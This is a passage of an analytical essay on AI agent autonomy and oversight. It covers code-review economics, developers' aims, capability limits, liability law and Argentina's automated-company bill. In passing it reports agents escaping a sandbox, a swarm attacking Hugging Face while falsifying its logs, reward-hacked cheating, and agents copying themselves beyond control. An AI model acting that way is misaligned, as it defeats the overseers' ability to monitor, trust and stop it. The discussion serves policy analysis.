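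He did not read every line of the code, but he kept control of the work. About two minutes into the main run, the agents began to interfere with each other's work, and he had their instructions changed. He spent most of the 11 days reading their outputs and correcting the process that produced the code. Even so, 19 known regressions (faults in things that had worked before) got past the tests and the AI reviewers, and the team later fixed them.

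GitHub kept more human review when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project produced more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, for around $120,000 in model usage and three weeks of the lead engineer's time. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases during the project. According to *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026), the work went through 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can inspect before merging. These averaged more than 6,000 lines each. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all of it.

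These projects support the claim that people want more work done when it becomes cheaper. Sumner writes that without agents his team would never have attempted the rewrite and would have kept fixing the same kinds of bug. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) similarly describes a rewrite of that size as unaffordable before agents. The value of going past the cap therefore includes projects that nobody would otherwise have started, which a comparison of labour costs leaves out.

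But agents are unusually well suited to rewriting existing software. As Engineer's Codex explains, the old program serves as a specification, so software can check much of the new one against it. Agents can still miss behaviour that nobody wrote down or tested. With a new product, there may be no reliable way to check the result.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a new product that OpenAI built entirely from agent-written code in an estimated tenth of the usual time. As the agents' output grew, people's capacity to check it became the bottleneck. The team made human review optional, assigned almost all review to other agents and let few checks block a change, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

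This was probably a sensible choice for a trial product with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers, because most faults would have done little harm. It wouldn't suit every fast-moving project, since a leaked customer database is just as hard to correct when high output means that waiting delays more work. Speed also created extra work for the team, whose engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up poor code until they handed most of that work to agents too.

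Julien Danjou chose to read every change when he moved a project into a programming language he was still learning. He estimates that generating the code would have taken a few days at most, but with review the project took three weeks to a month.

### Where agents still need people

Outside such favourable projects, people do much more than approve finished work. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished fewer than half of even the two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so people had to steer, finish or drop the rest. Removing a final approval would therefore raise output less than the formula implies.

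Even on OpenAI's trial product, engineers set the priorities, turned users' feedback into criteria for success and checked the outcomes. Lopopolo reports that an agent could eventually complete a new feature from a single instruction, asking for help only when it needed a person's judgement. But early progress was slow because the agents lacked the tools and structure they needed, and Lopopolo warns other teams not to expect the same result without a similar investment.

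AI research may be moving in the same direction. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This is an executive's judgement, not a measurement, and it concerns AI that assists scientists rather than AI that works without them.

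Faster agents can also move the bottleneck to somebody else. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Repairs take time and the ledger may not yet show every fix, but finding flaws faster would do little good until maintainers could keep up. Anthropic can't solve that by removing its own reviewers, because the overloaded maintainers work elsewhere.

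### What less frequent checks would save

The invented firm could review a random quarter of its changes instead of all of them. This would cost $6,250 a week and raise the cap to 32-fold, but reviewers would stop only a quarter as many faults, so stopping each one would still cost $3,571. If full review is worth its price, random sampling gives up three quarters of the benefit. Sampling is mainly useful for measuring how often the agent goes wrong.

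Sampling works better when the firm can predict which changes are risky. Suppose the riskiest quarter of changes contains 80% of the faults. Reviewers who checked only those changes would stop 5.6 faults a week, at about $1,100 each. Checking the rest would stop another 1.4, at about $13,400 each. The firm could then review only the riskiest quarter, unless faults in the rest were very expensive.

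Review by other AI systems would save the most human time. If an AI reviewer caught 70% of faults, as human reviewers do, three a week would go live, the same as now. People could still check everything after the AI review, but at best they would stop 2.1 more faults a week, at a cost of about $11,900 each.

AI reviewers may share the writer's blind spots. A second AI reviewer would cut the three remaining faults to 0.9 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but it would catch none of them if both missed the same faults. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which makes shared blind spots more likely. Sumner sensibly hides the writer's reasoning from the reviewers, but this can't remove weaknesses that come from the model itself.

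An AI supervisor can also do well in one place and badly in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that ran an office vending machine at Anthropic. Anthropic gave it a better model and better oversight tools, including a second agent as its "CEO", and results there improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A firm should therefore test its AI reviewers by planting errors in its own work, as it would with human reviewers.

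The most promising option is for people to review only changes the firm can't undo. Suppose a tenth of the changes are irreversible, for example because they delete records or send out customer data. Reviewing those 50 changes would take 25 hours and cost $2,500 a week. If faults were spread evenly, reviewers would stop only 0.7 a week. But if all the $10 million disasters came from irreversible changes, reviewing those changes would prevent the same $70,000 of expected losses as reviewing everything, at a tenth of the cost.

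| Arrangement | Human review per week | Share of the $25,000 saved | Harmful faults that go live | Cap from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review every change | 250 hours | 0% | 3 | 8-fold |
| People review a random quarter | 62.5 hours | 75% | 8.25 | 32-fold |
| People review the riskiest quarter | 62.5 hours | 75% | 4.4 | 32-fold |
| People review the irreversible tenth | 25 hours | 90% | 9.3, mostly reversible | 80-fold |
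| AI reviews every change | None | 100%, less the cost of the AI | 3, if it catches 70% | None |
| AI reviews every change and people review the irreversible tenth | 25 hours | 90%, less the cost of the AI | About 2.8, if their mistakes are independent | 80-fold |

The last combination would let through slightly fewer faults than the firm's present practice and use a tenth of the reviewers' time. This result depends on the AI reviewer being as good as assumed and on the firm knowing which changes are irreversible. Such changes can be hard to recognize. For example, restoring a web page doesn't undo a leak that the faulty version caused.

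### How much of the gain needs full autonomy

Very little of the economic gain at the hypothetical firm depends on removing human review. With full review, the firm keeps 87.5% of the possible $200,000 weekly saving on labour, and reviewing only irreversible changes would raise that to almost 99%. Even if the firm stopped reviewing irreversible changes too, the agent would still be semi-autonomous as long as engineers could halt it.

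Keeping the ability to halt an agent also costs money. At $100 an hour, an engineer watching around the clock would cost $16,800 a week. That and the $2,500 for reviewing irreversible changes add up to just under a tenth of the possible saving. Full autonomy could save at most that much more here. The share would shrink as the firm grew, because the cost of a watcher doesn't rise with every change. At 5,000 changes a week, it would be about 2% if one watcher were still enough. Letting the agent bypass its permissions wouldn't help it write more code for the firm's website.

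Full autonomy would be worth more where nearly every action is irreversible, where a person can't respond in time, or where output grows so much that even selective review becomes a bottleneck. At 50,000 changes a week, reviewing only the irreversible tenth would take 2,500 hours. But the firm could first make more of the agent's work reversible by keeping backups, delaying payments, and releasing changes to a few customers before the rest. Each step would raise the cap without taking away anyone's ability to stop the agent.

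## Comparing developers' aims with the calls for restraint

If full autonomy adds so little to an ordinary firm's savings, the leading AI developers may not be trying to build it. Their documents mostly describe less autonomous systems, which do days of work alone while people keep control of them.

### What the developers want to build

OpenAI exists to build artificial general intelligence, which its 2018 charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal".

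In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had met the first goal, based on its own measurements. By "intern" it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a fairly low bar, because the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

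The 2028 system is meant to be more independent. OpenAI wants it to work under human supervision, but Fortune describes it as able to set its own research questions. If so, only responsible oversight would keep it from being fully autonomous by Adewumi and colleagues' definition. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a note that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", which TechRadar used as the title of an article.

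Anthropic's aims are similar. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described AI that works autonomously on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warns that self-improvement has begun across the industry and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Google DeepMind has described its goal as a universal assistant that can plan and act on a user's behalf, and it presents its "AI co-scientist", which proposes hypotheses, as a collaborator for human researchers.

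Developers therefore say openly that they want agents to work unattended for long stretches, but none of these documents describes a plan to build an agent that nobody can stop. If such an agent appears, it will more likely be a by-product of capability. An agent that has learned to get around obstacles for days can also get around a sandbox, as OpenAI's did in July. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has also raised the possibility of "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. A rule against deliberately building agents beyond human control would not forbid anything these companies say they want.

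### What the calls for restraint would stop

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Both proposals would limit capability, so the invented firm could comply with them while running its present agent with nobody watching.

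Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, is more concerned with what agents are free to do. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), he compares these agents to cars with defective brakes and wants the US government to impose a temporary recall until developers can fix them. He had earlier asked for less, telling PBS that the industry needed evolving standards for monitoring and sandboxes. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the word "powerful" rather vague and argues that the issue is whether people can control the models and whether the models can move freely around the internet.

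The false police tip supports Marcus's view, because it came from a small commercial model. But Amodei makes a good case that capability matters too, because a more capable swarm that was as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage. A recall would also take products away from customers without covering developers' own tests, where the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

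In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of system instead of a ban. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other weighs those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals to pursue in the world. Researchers could use it to study diseases or AI safety, or as a guardrail for agents. Before the invented firm's agent deployed a change, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of the change causing serious harm, and ordinary software would block it if the estimate was above a set threshold.

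The paper is a research plan, so the main doubt is whether anyone can build a system like this that performs as well as the best agents. Another doubt is whether it would stay non-agentic, since someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and have other software carry out each answer. Developers would therefore have to restrict both how they train a Scientist AI and how people use it.

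These proposals work quite differently when applied to the connected agent, which holds its own credentials and could start a copy of itself on a rented server.

| Proposal | What it asks to stop | Main target | The connected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Capability | Unaffected |
| Miotti | Developing superintelligence | Capability | Unaffected |
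| Marcus | Selling open-ended agents with internet access | Autonomy and access | Off the market |
| Scientist AI | Relying on highly capable general agents | Agency combined with capability | Replaced, or placed behind a guardrail |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Developing fully autonomous agents | Autonomy | Not built |

### When restraint hands the field to others

Developers often reply that if one company holds back alone, a less careful one will take its place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. They wrote that no lab could slow down unilaterally because of "intense competitive pressure". Amodei (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries in *We Must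 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

A simple model helps to test this. Suppose two developers are level. If only one of them races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. Each developer that races also imposes an expected harm on both, equal to the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause each of them. The table gives developer A's result for two sizes of that harm.

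| Choices | A's payoff if each racer adds a harm of 4 | A's payoff if each racer adds a harm of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | 6 | −2 |
| Only B races | −14 | −22 |
| Both race | −8 | −24 |

With a harm of 4, A does better by racing whatever B does (6 instead of 0, or −8 instead of −14). The same is true of B, so both race and end up at −8, although both would have preferred 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and here the competition argument holds. With a harm of 12, A does better by holding back whatever B does, and the argument fails. In general, a developer does better by racing as long as the competitive gain exceeds the added harm that it would itself suffer. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, so a race can be rational for both companies and still be very bad for the public.

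Lack of trust can also be the only obstacle to restraint. Suppose the harm is 4 and falling behind still costs 10, but getting ahead is worth only 3. A would then lose 1 by racing alone, so it would hold back if it were confident that B would too, and would race otherwise. Reliable inspection might be enough in this case. In the full dilemma, A would race even if it trusted B to hold back, so an agreement would also need a penalty for racing, greater than 6 in this example.

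The argument depends on how much a developer gives up, so it is much weaker for autonomy than for capability. A company that stops improving its models may lose its customers within months, but one that keeps its sandboxes, logs and ability to halt an agent gives up far less, as the invented firm's costs suggest. AI research may be an exception if human supervision becomes the main thing slowing it down.

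The evidence is mixed on whether others fill the gap when one developer holds back. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power it gave to certain training runs of that model fell by 59.2% in a week, and runs of its other models took up about 85% of what was freed. If work moves that easily inside one company, it could also move between companies. But this work moved to models that had not raised the same security concerns, which was presumably acceptable. Restraint may also spread. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become more interested in those practices. This is his account of his own company's influence, and a popular safety practice is much easier to copy than a slowdown.

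A developer can hold back alone, at least for a while. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". The argument from national competition also leaves some room for restraint. Anthropic maintains that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. A country with a lead can give up part of it to proceed more cautiously. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

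The companies' interests still matter when the companies propose the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. An agreement that slows everyone equally would tend to preserve the leader's position. That is a reason for outsiders to set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are a bad idea.

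### Altman and Brockman's proposal and Kaplan's reply

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that competing labs could share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

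Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since Pachocki does want a stopping point, but the limit can't stop anyone until someone sets a number for it.

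The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of its training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5's loss and about 0.76 for the loss at which the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in where a limit is set could matter a great deal.

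Measuring perplexity has an advantage over limiting computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on computing power would miss those gains, whereas perplexity reflects them when they improve pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but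 score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The labs' losses also aren't comparable, because each company measures them on its own private code.

Ivanov estimates the size of the loophole in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that carried over to the leading labs, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. More reinforcement learning could also make agents harder to control, since such training rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating.

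### Would a limit on capability limit autonomy?

A limit on perplexity wouldn't directly restrict an agent's autonomy. The firm's sandboxed agent and its connected agent could run on the same model, with the same perplexity, and differ only in their credentials, their internet access and whether a person approves their changes. Perplexity is fixed before anyone makes those choices, so a developer could stay well within the limit and still give an agent everything it needs to escape human control.

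A capability limit could reduce unintended autonomy, because a weaker model is less able to break out of a sandbox or hide what it is doing. But a limit set above today's frontier would still permit the models that attacked Hugging Face. A limit on autonomy, meanwhile, could still let a closely supervised automated researcher help build superintelligence, which supporters of the 2025 statement want to prohibit.

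Altman and Brockman's monitoring condition is more promising than their yardstick because it ties permitted capability to what people can oversee. The condition may already be hard to meet, since the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The people monitoring agents also need the authority to act on what they find, which OpenAI's staff lacked before the July break-in. A sensible threshold would therefore require a company to show that it can both monitor and stop its agents.

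Kaplan's stated aim, to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, would limit autonomy in one activity. Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits for the same purpose, and Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access to the company. Loss figures don't show who approved a training run, which credentials the agents hold or whether a stop order reaches every copy, but such evaluators could check all three.

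## Working out who answers for an agent's actions

An outside evaluator can establish who approved a training run and who gave an agent its credentials. It is harder to decide whether those people should answer for what the agent then does, and one argument against full autonomy depends on that question. When somebody suffers serious harm, there should be a person who can answer for it. People can fairly answer only for what they could foresee and control. A fully autonomous agent does things that nobody foresaw and nobody can stop, so nobody can fairly answer for them, and developers shouldn't build it. If this is right, the need for accountability limits how much autonomy developers should give an agent, even if catastrophe is very unlikely.

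### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He considered machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, so that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do. Matthias argued that when such a machine causes harm, blaming either of them would be unjust, because neither has enough control over it. The result is a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm. Matthias didn't call for a ban, because he thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic and that society would have to face the gap.

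Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion in *Killer Robots* (2007), which is about weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, the commanding officer didn't pick the target, and punishing a machine that can't suffer makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for deaths like these, and concluded that armies shouldn't use the weapons. The argument about AI agents has the same form, but the premise that somebody must be responsible is easier to accept for killing in war than for a broken checkout page.

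Putting a person back in charge, the obvious remedy, can make matters worse, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explained in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little power over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

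In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver had reportedly been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had the car's built-in emergency braking switched off while its own software was driving, and relied on the driver to react in time.

Elish's point counts against the simple argument that a firm becomes accountable by having someone sign off on an agent's actions. If that person can't realistically catch an error, the firm has only chosen in advance whom to blame for it.

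### Answering without control

"Answering" for a harm can mean paying for it, explaining it, taking the blame or stopping it from continuing. It is plausible that people can be blamed only for what they could foresee and control, but the law has never accepted that they must pay only for such harms.

Under strict liability, someone who keeps a tiger pays for the harm it does if it escapes, however good the cage was. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even ones the employer had forbidden. Extending these rules to AI agents would take some legal work. Vicarious liability requires that the employee has committed a legal wrong, which an agent can't do because it isn't a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) treats strict liability for those who deploy agents as an open question. But a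 legislature could settle that question now, and the agents' autonomy wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

Even ordinary negligence law demands less foresight than the argument assumes. Courts ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Blycha and colleagues cite a case in which Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and caused an explosion that nobody would have expected. In 1963 the House of Lords still found the Post Office liable, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. Similarly, after the incidents of 2026, a firm that gives a capable agent open internet access can foresee that it might break into somebody's systems, though not whose. Blycha and colleagues conclude that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and so can't be a defence.

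People can also have control before the harm occurs. A drunk driver has little control at the moment of the crash but had plenty when picking up the keys. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent that deletes a company's live systems: people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use, and calling the deletion "autonomous" hides those decisions. A defender of the responsibility gap can rightly reply that this makes the deployer reckless, which isn't as bad as choosing the harm, but the remaining gap is much smaller than the one Matthias described.

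Companies have had little success in shifting responsibility to their AI systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other alleged incidents, claiming that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The court has yet to rule, but the state was able to identify a defendant even though nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack.

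More often, too many parties could be responsible. An agent may combine one company's model with another's scaffold and a third's data, and each company can blame the other two. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem, and argue that agents worsen the existing imbalance in what these companies know about one another's contributions. A law could help by letting the victim sue the firm that deployed the agent, which could then seek to recover the money from its suppliers. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but its new Product Liability Directive covers software and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

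Matthias's argument is also too broad to single out full autonomy, since it concerns learning machines in general. If unpredictability removed responsibility, it would do so for the sandboxed agent as well, because nobody can predict all the code that agent writes. Anyone who accepts the argument as a reason for a ban would have to give up many systems already in use.

### What compensation leaves out

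Paying compensation doesn't establish what happened. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to demand repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The government settled a class action in 2020 without admitting liability, but it took a royal commission, which reported in 2023, to establish who had known what. Explaining what an agent did depends on logs. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their logs, so a firm needs records that its agents can't edit.

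Compensating victims also doesn't settle who is to blame. Usually somebody was careless and deserves the blame. But a firm could test an agent thoroughly, limit its permissions and still suffer a failure that no reasonable person would have expected. Then nobody is to blame, just as nobody may be to blame for a rare side effect of a well-tested drug. That is hard on the victims, but many countries accept it in medicine and compensate people without finding fault.

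Insolvency is a bigger practical problem, because an owner who can't pay has less reason to be careful. Suppose again that one in 1,000 of the invented firm's harmful faults causes a $10 million disaster, and that the firm is worth $2 million. Its yearly figures, leaving out the smaller faults, are as follows:

| Per year | With human approval | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disasters | 0.16 | 0.52 |
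| Chance of at least one disaster | 14% | 41% |
| Cost of review | $1.3 million | $0 |
| Owners' expected loss if uninsured (at most $2 million) | $0.29 million | $0.81 million |
| Insurance premium that just covers expected claims | $1.56 million | $5.2 million |
| **Total if uninsured** | **$1.59 million** | **$0.81 million** |
| **Total if fully insured** | **$2.86 million** | **$5.2 million** |

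Having to carry full insurance makes it cheaper for a firm to keep its reviewers, whom it would otherwise save money by removing. If all the disasters come from the tenth of its changes that are irreversible, the insured firm would save even more by reviewing only those. Review would then cost $130,000, which together with the lower premium comes to $1.69 million.

Blycha and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage firms from using agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. A firm worth $2 million might be unable to afford the premiums. But if it can't, its customers and the public are already bearing that risk without being paid for it.

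Insurance also has limits, because no insurer could cover the worst outcomes that the UN panel has in mind, and no payment can compensate the dead. For harms of that size, a lawsuit would come too late to help the victims, and the threat of one is too small to deter anyone who might gain a great deal by taking the risk.

Liability also fails when nobody can find the owner. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company, with organisations dealing only with registered agents. This could keep an anonymous agent from opening an account or renting a server, as long as banks and hosting companies check the registry. It would do little to stop someone from running an unregistered agent on their own hardware.

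### Argentina's companies without people

Argentina could become one of the first countries to test how much of this the law can do without. According to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, its current law doesn't allow for a company with no people behind it. In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace that law, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026). Under Article 14, a company of any type would be an "automated company" if AI agents or other autonomous software carried on its business without employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. The company would use its own assets to pay for harm its agents cause. Article 14 doesn't add requirements for minimum capital, insurance or a named human supervisor.

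The bill also creates a company type for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO runs wholly or partly on a protocol, a set of technical and governance rules that is often software on a blockchain. It needs more people than an automated company, including a promoter who sets it up and a human legal representative for acts that require one. Its protocol must track who holds each stake.

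Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that the promoter is a human who answers without limit for the company's obligations at formation. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because Article 262 limits the promoter's liability to the obligations of setting up and registering the company, and ends it once the registered company takes them over. The bill also requires only that the promoter be a "person", which elsewhere in the text includes companies, whereas it requires the representative to be human. The representative answers only for intentional wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breaches of the law, the company's statutes or its instructions. If the protocol ruined a customer without any such misconduct, neither the promoter nor the representative would have to pay.

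Courts would keep the useful power to look past a company to its partners or controllers if somebody used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof that the partners or controllers meant to defraud anyone. But the bill would require courts to use this power restrictively.

Neither Article 14 nor the articles on DAOs require anyone to be able to stop the software. One ground for dissolving a DAO is that it has permanently lost access to its protocol, so the drafters evidently foresaw a company that nobody can control any longer. Dissolution would end the DAO's legal existence, but its software could keep running on the blockchain.

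Pessarini (2026) reported in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* that the bill was still before congressional committees in late September. Deputy Marcela Pagano has proposed an alternative, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (Cámara de Diputados). It would require every automated company to name a person living in Argentina who answers for its lawful operation. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, the managers and partners who allowed this would be personally liable for obligations arising during the vacancy. Larger or riskier companies would need insurance, and every automated company would have to keep records that let an auditor reconstruct important decisions.

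Pagano's version fills most of the gaps in the government's. But neither gives the responsible person the power to halt the system, and without that power the post could become a moral crumple zone created by statute.

### Milei, Harari and Ball

Milei set out his case in the Financial Times in June. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins quotes him as saying, "Human shareholders may participate, but are not required." According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026), Milei considers limited liability a precondition for the existence of useful agents, because they exercise judgement in unpredictable surroundings. He compares the change to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which let investors risk no more than they had put in.

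Milei also objects to a 2023 American decision, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in which a court found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, which would leave its members without limited liability. The case doesn't support him on accountability, because it suggests that courts can already hold people responsible for an autonomous organisation under existing law, and his bill would protect those people. There may be good economic reasons for that protection, but it would widen the gap between the harm an agent can do and what its owners must pay.

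The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper that human chief executives fear ten years in prison more than bankruptcy. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) quotes his argument that an AI chief executive would be "a purely corporate entity" and would presumably do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for it amounts to death. In the longer extracts in La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026), he warns that such companies would become experts in legal loopholes. He also recalls the Dutch East India Company's conduct in Asia, where it burned Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled an empire from the city it built in its place. He fears an "AI state" whose people would find it even harder to rebel.

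Milei answered that ordinary companies can't go to prison either, and that fines, confiscation and forced liquidation deter them well enough. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* quotes his condition that these threats could work "if an AI agent values its own survival, continuity, or resources". That condition seriously weakens his argument, because liquidation wouldn't deter an agent that doesn't value its survival, and an agent that does would have a motive to hide its assets and resist being shut down, which is the behaviour that safety researchers most want to avoid. The comparison with ordinary companies doesn't hold either. Trowers & Hamlins point out that corporate accountability has always relied on the people behind the company, because courts can disqualify directors, make them pay or send them to prison.

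Milei's best argument is that autonomous organisations may appear whether or not the law allows them, and that authorities can monitor, fine and dissolve those that register. Registration does solve the problem of untraceable owners, but it would solve more if the bill also required insurance and a working shutdown mechanism.

Dean Ball of OpenAI has suggested that fully autonomous corporations may need a global ban. A ban in one country would be of limited use if such a company could register in another and trade from there. The case for a ban is weak when an automated company has a solvent owner and a tested off-switch, because it is then an ordinary business staffed by AI agents. The case is far stronger for a company that no human owns or can halt, especially if its agents fund themselves.

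### Who answers for a bad change

Suppose one of the invented firm's faulty changes exposes every customer's address. The table compares the present arrangement, the same agent without the approval step, and a copy that the connected agent has started on a rented server the firm can't control.

| | With approval | Without approval | Copy beyond the firm's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The firm | The firm | The firm, if investigators trace the copy to it |
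| Who explains | The reviewer and the manager | The manager and the engineers, from the logs | Perhaps nobody |
| Who deserves blame | The reviewer, if the fault was easy to see; otherwise perhaps the manager | The manager, if removing approval was careless | Whoever gave the agent such broad credentials |
| Who can prevent more harm | The engineers | The engineers | Nobody |

The approval step puts the reviewer's name on the change, so an angry manager will probably blame the reviewer first. This is fair if the reviewer approved an obvious fault, but not if the fault was silent and had passed every test, or if the reviewer was hurrying because the manager expects more reviews than the staff have time for.

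Removing the approval step doesn't open a responsibility gap. The firm still pays, and responsibility moves from the reviewer to the manager, who already had more power over the outcome. Accountability might even become clearer. But customers would be less safe, because more faults would go live.

But if the firm moves its agent into an Argentine automated company with $50,000 in assets, customers who lost a total of $10 million could recover only half a cent on the dollar, unless a judge agreed to hold the firm itself liable.

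### A supervisor or an owner who can stop it

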